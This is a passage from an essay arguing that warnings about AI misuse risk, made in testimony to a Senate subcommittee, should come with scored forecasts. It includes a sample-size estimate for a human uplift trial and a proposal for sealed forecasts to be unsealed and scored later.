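- a number and a date, for example a 40% chance that by July 2026 the best model would at least triple the odds of success
- the same forecast with the safeguards switched on, so that each could have its own score
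- what result would make the witness withdraw the warning
- what smaller signs to expect first, and roughly when
- who would run the trial and who would pay for it

By a standard approximation, if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need about 150 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. That is twice the size of Hong's groups. Detecting a doubling would take about 450 per group. These groups are large for an eight-week laboratory study, but the study's cost would be small compared with what companies spend on AI.

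Some of the details would be too dangerous to publish, but a witness could still give the subcommittee a sealed forecast along with the private briefing and agree to let the senators publish its score later. They could then have called Amodei back in July 2026 and unsealed his forecast.
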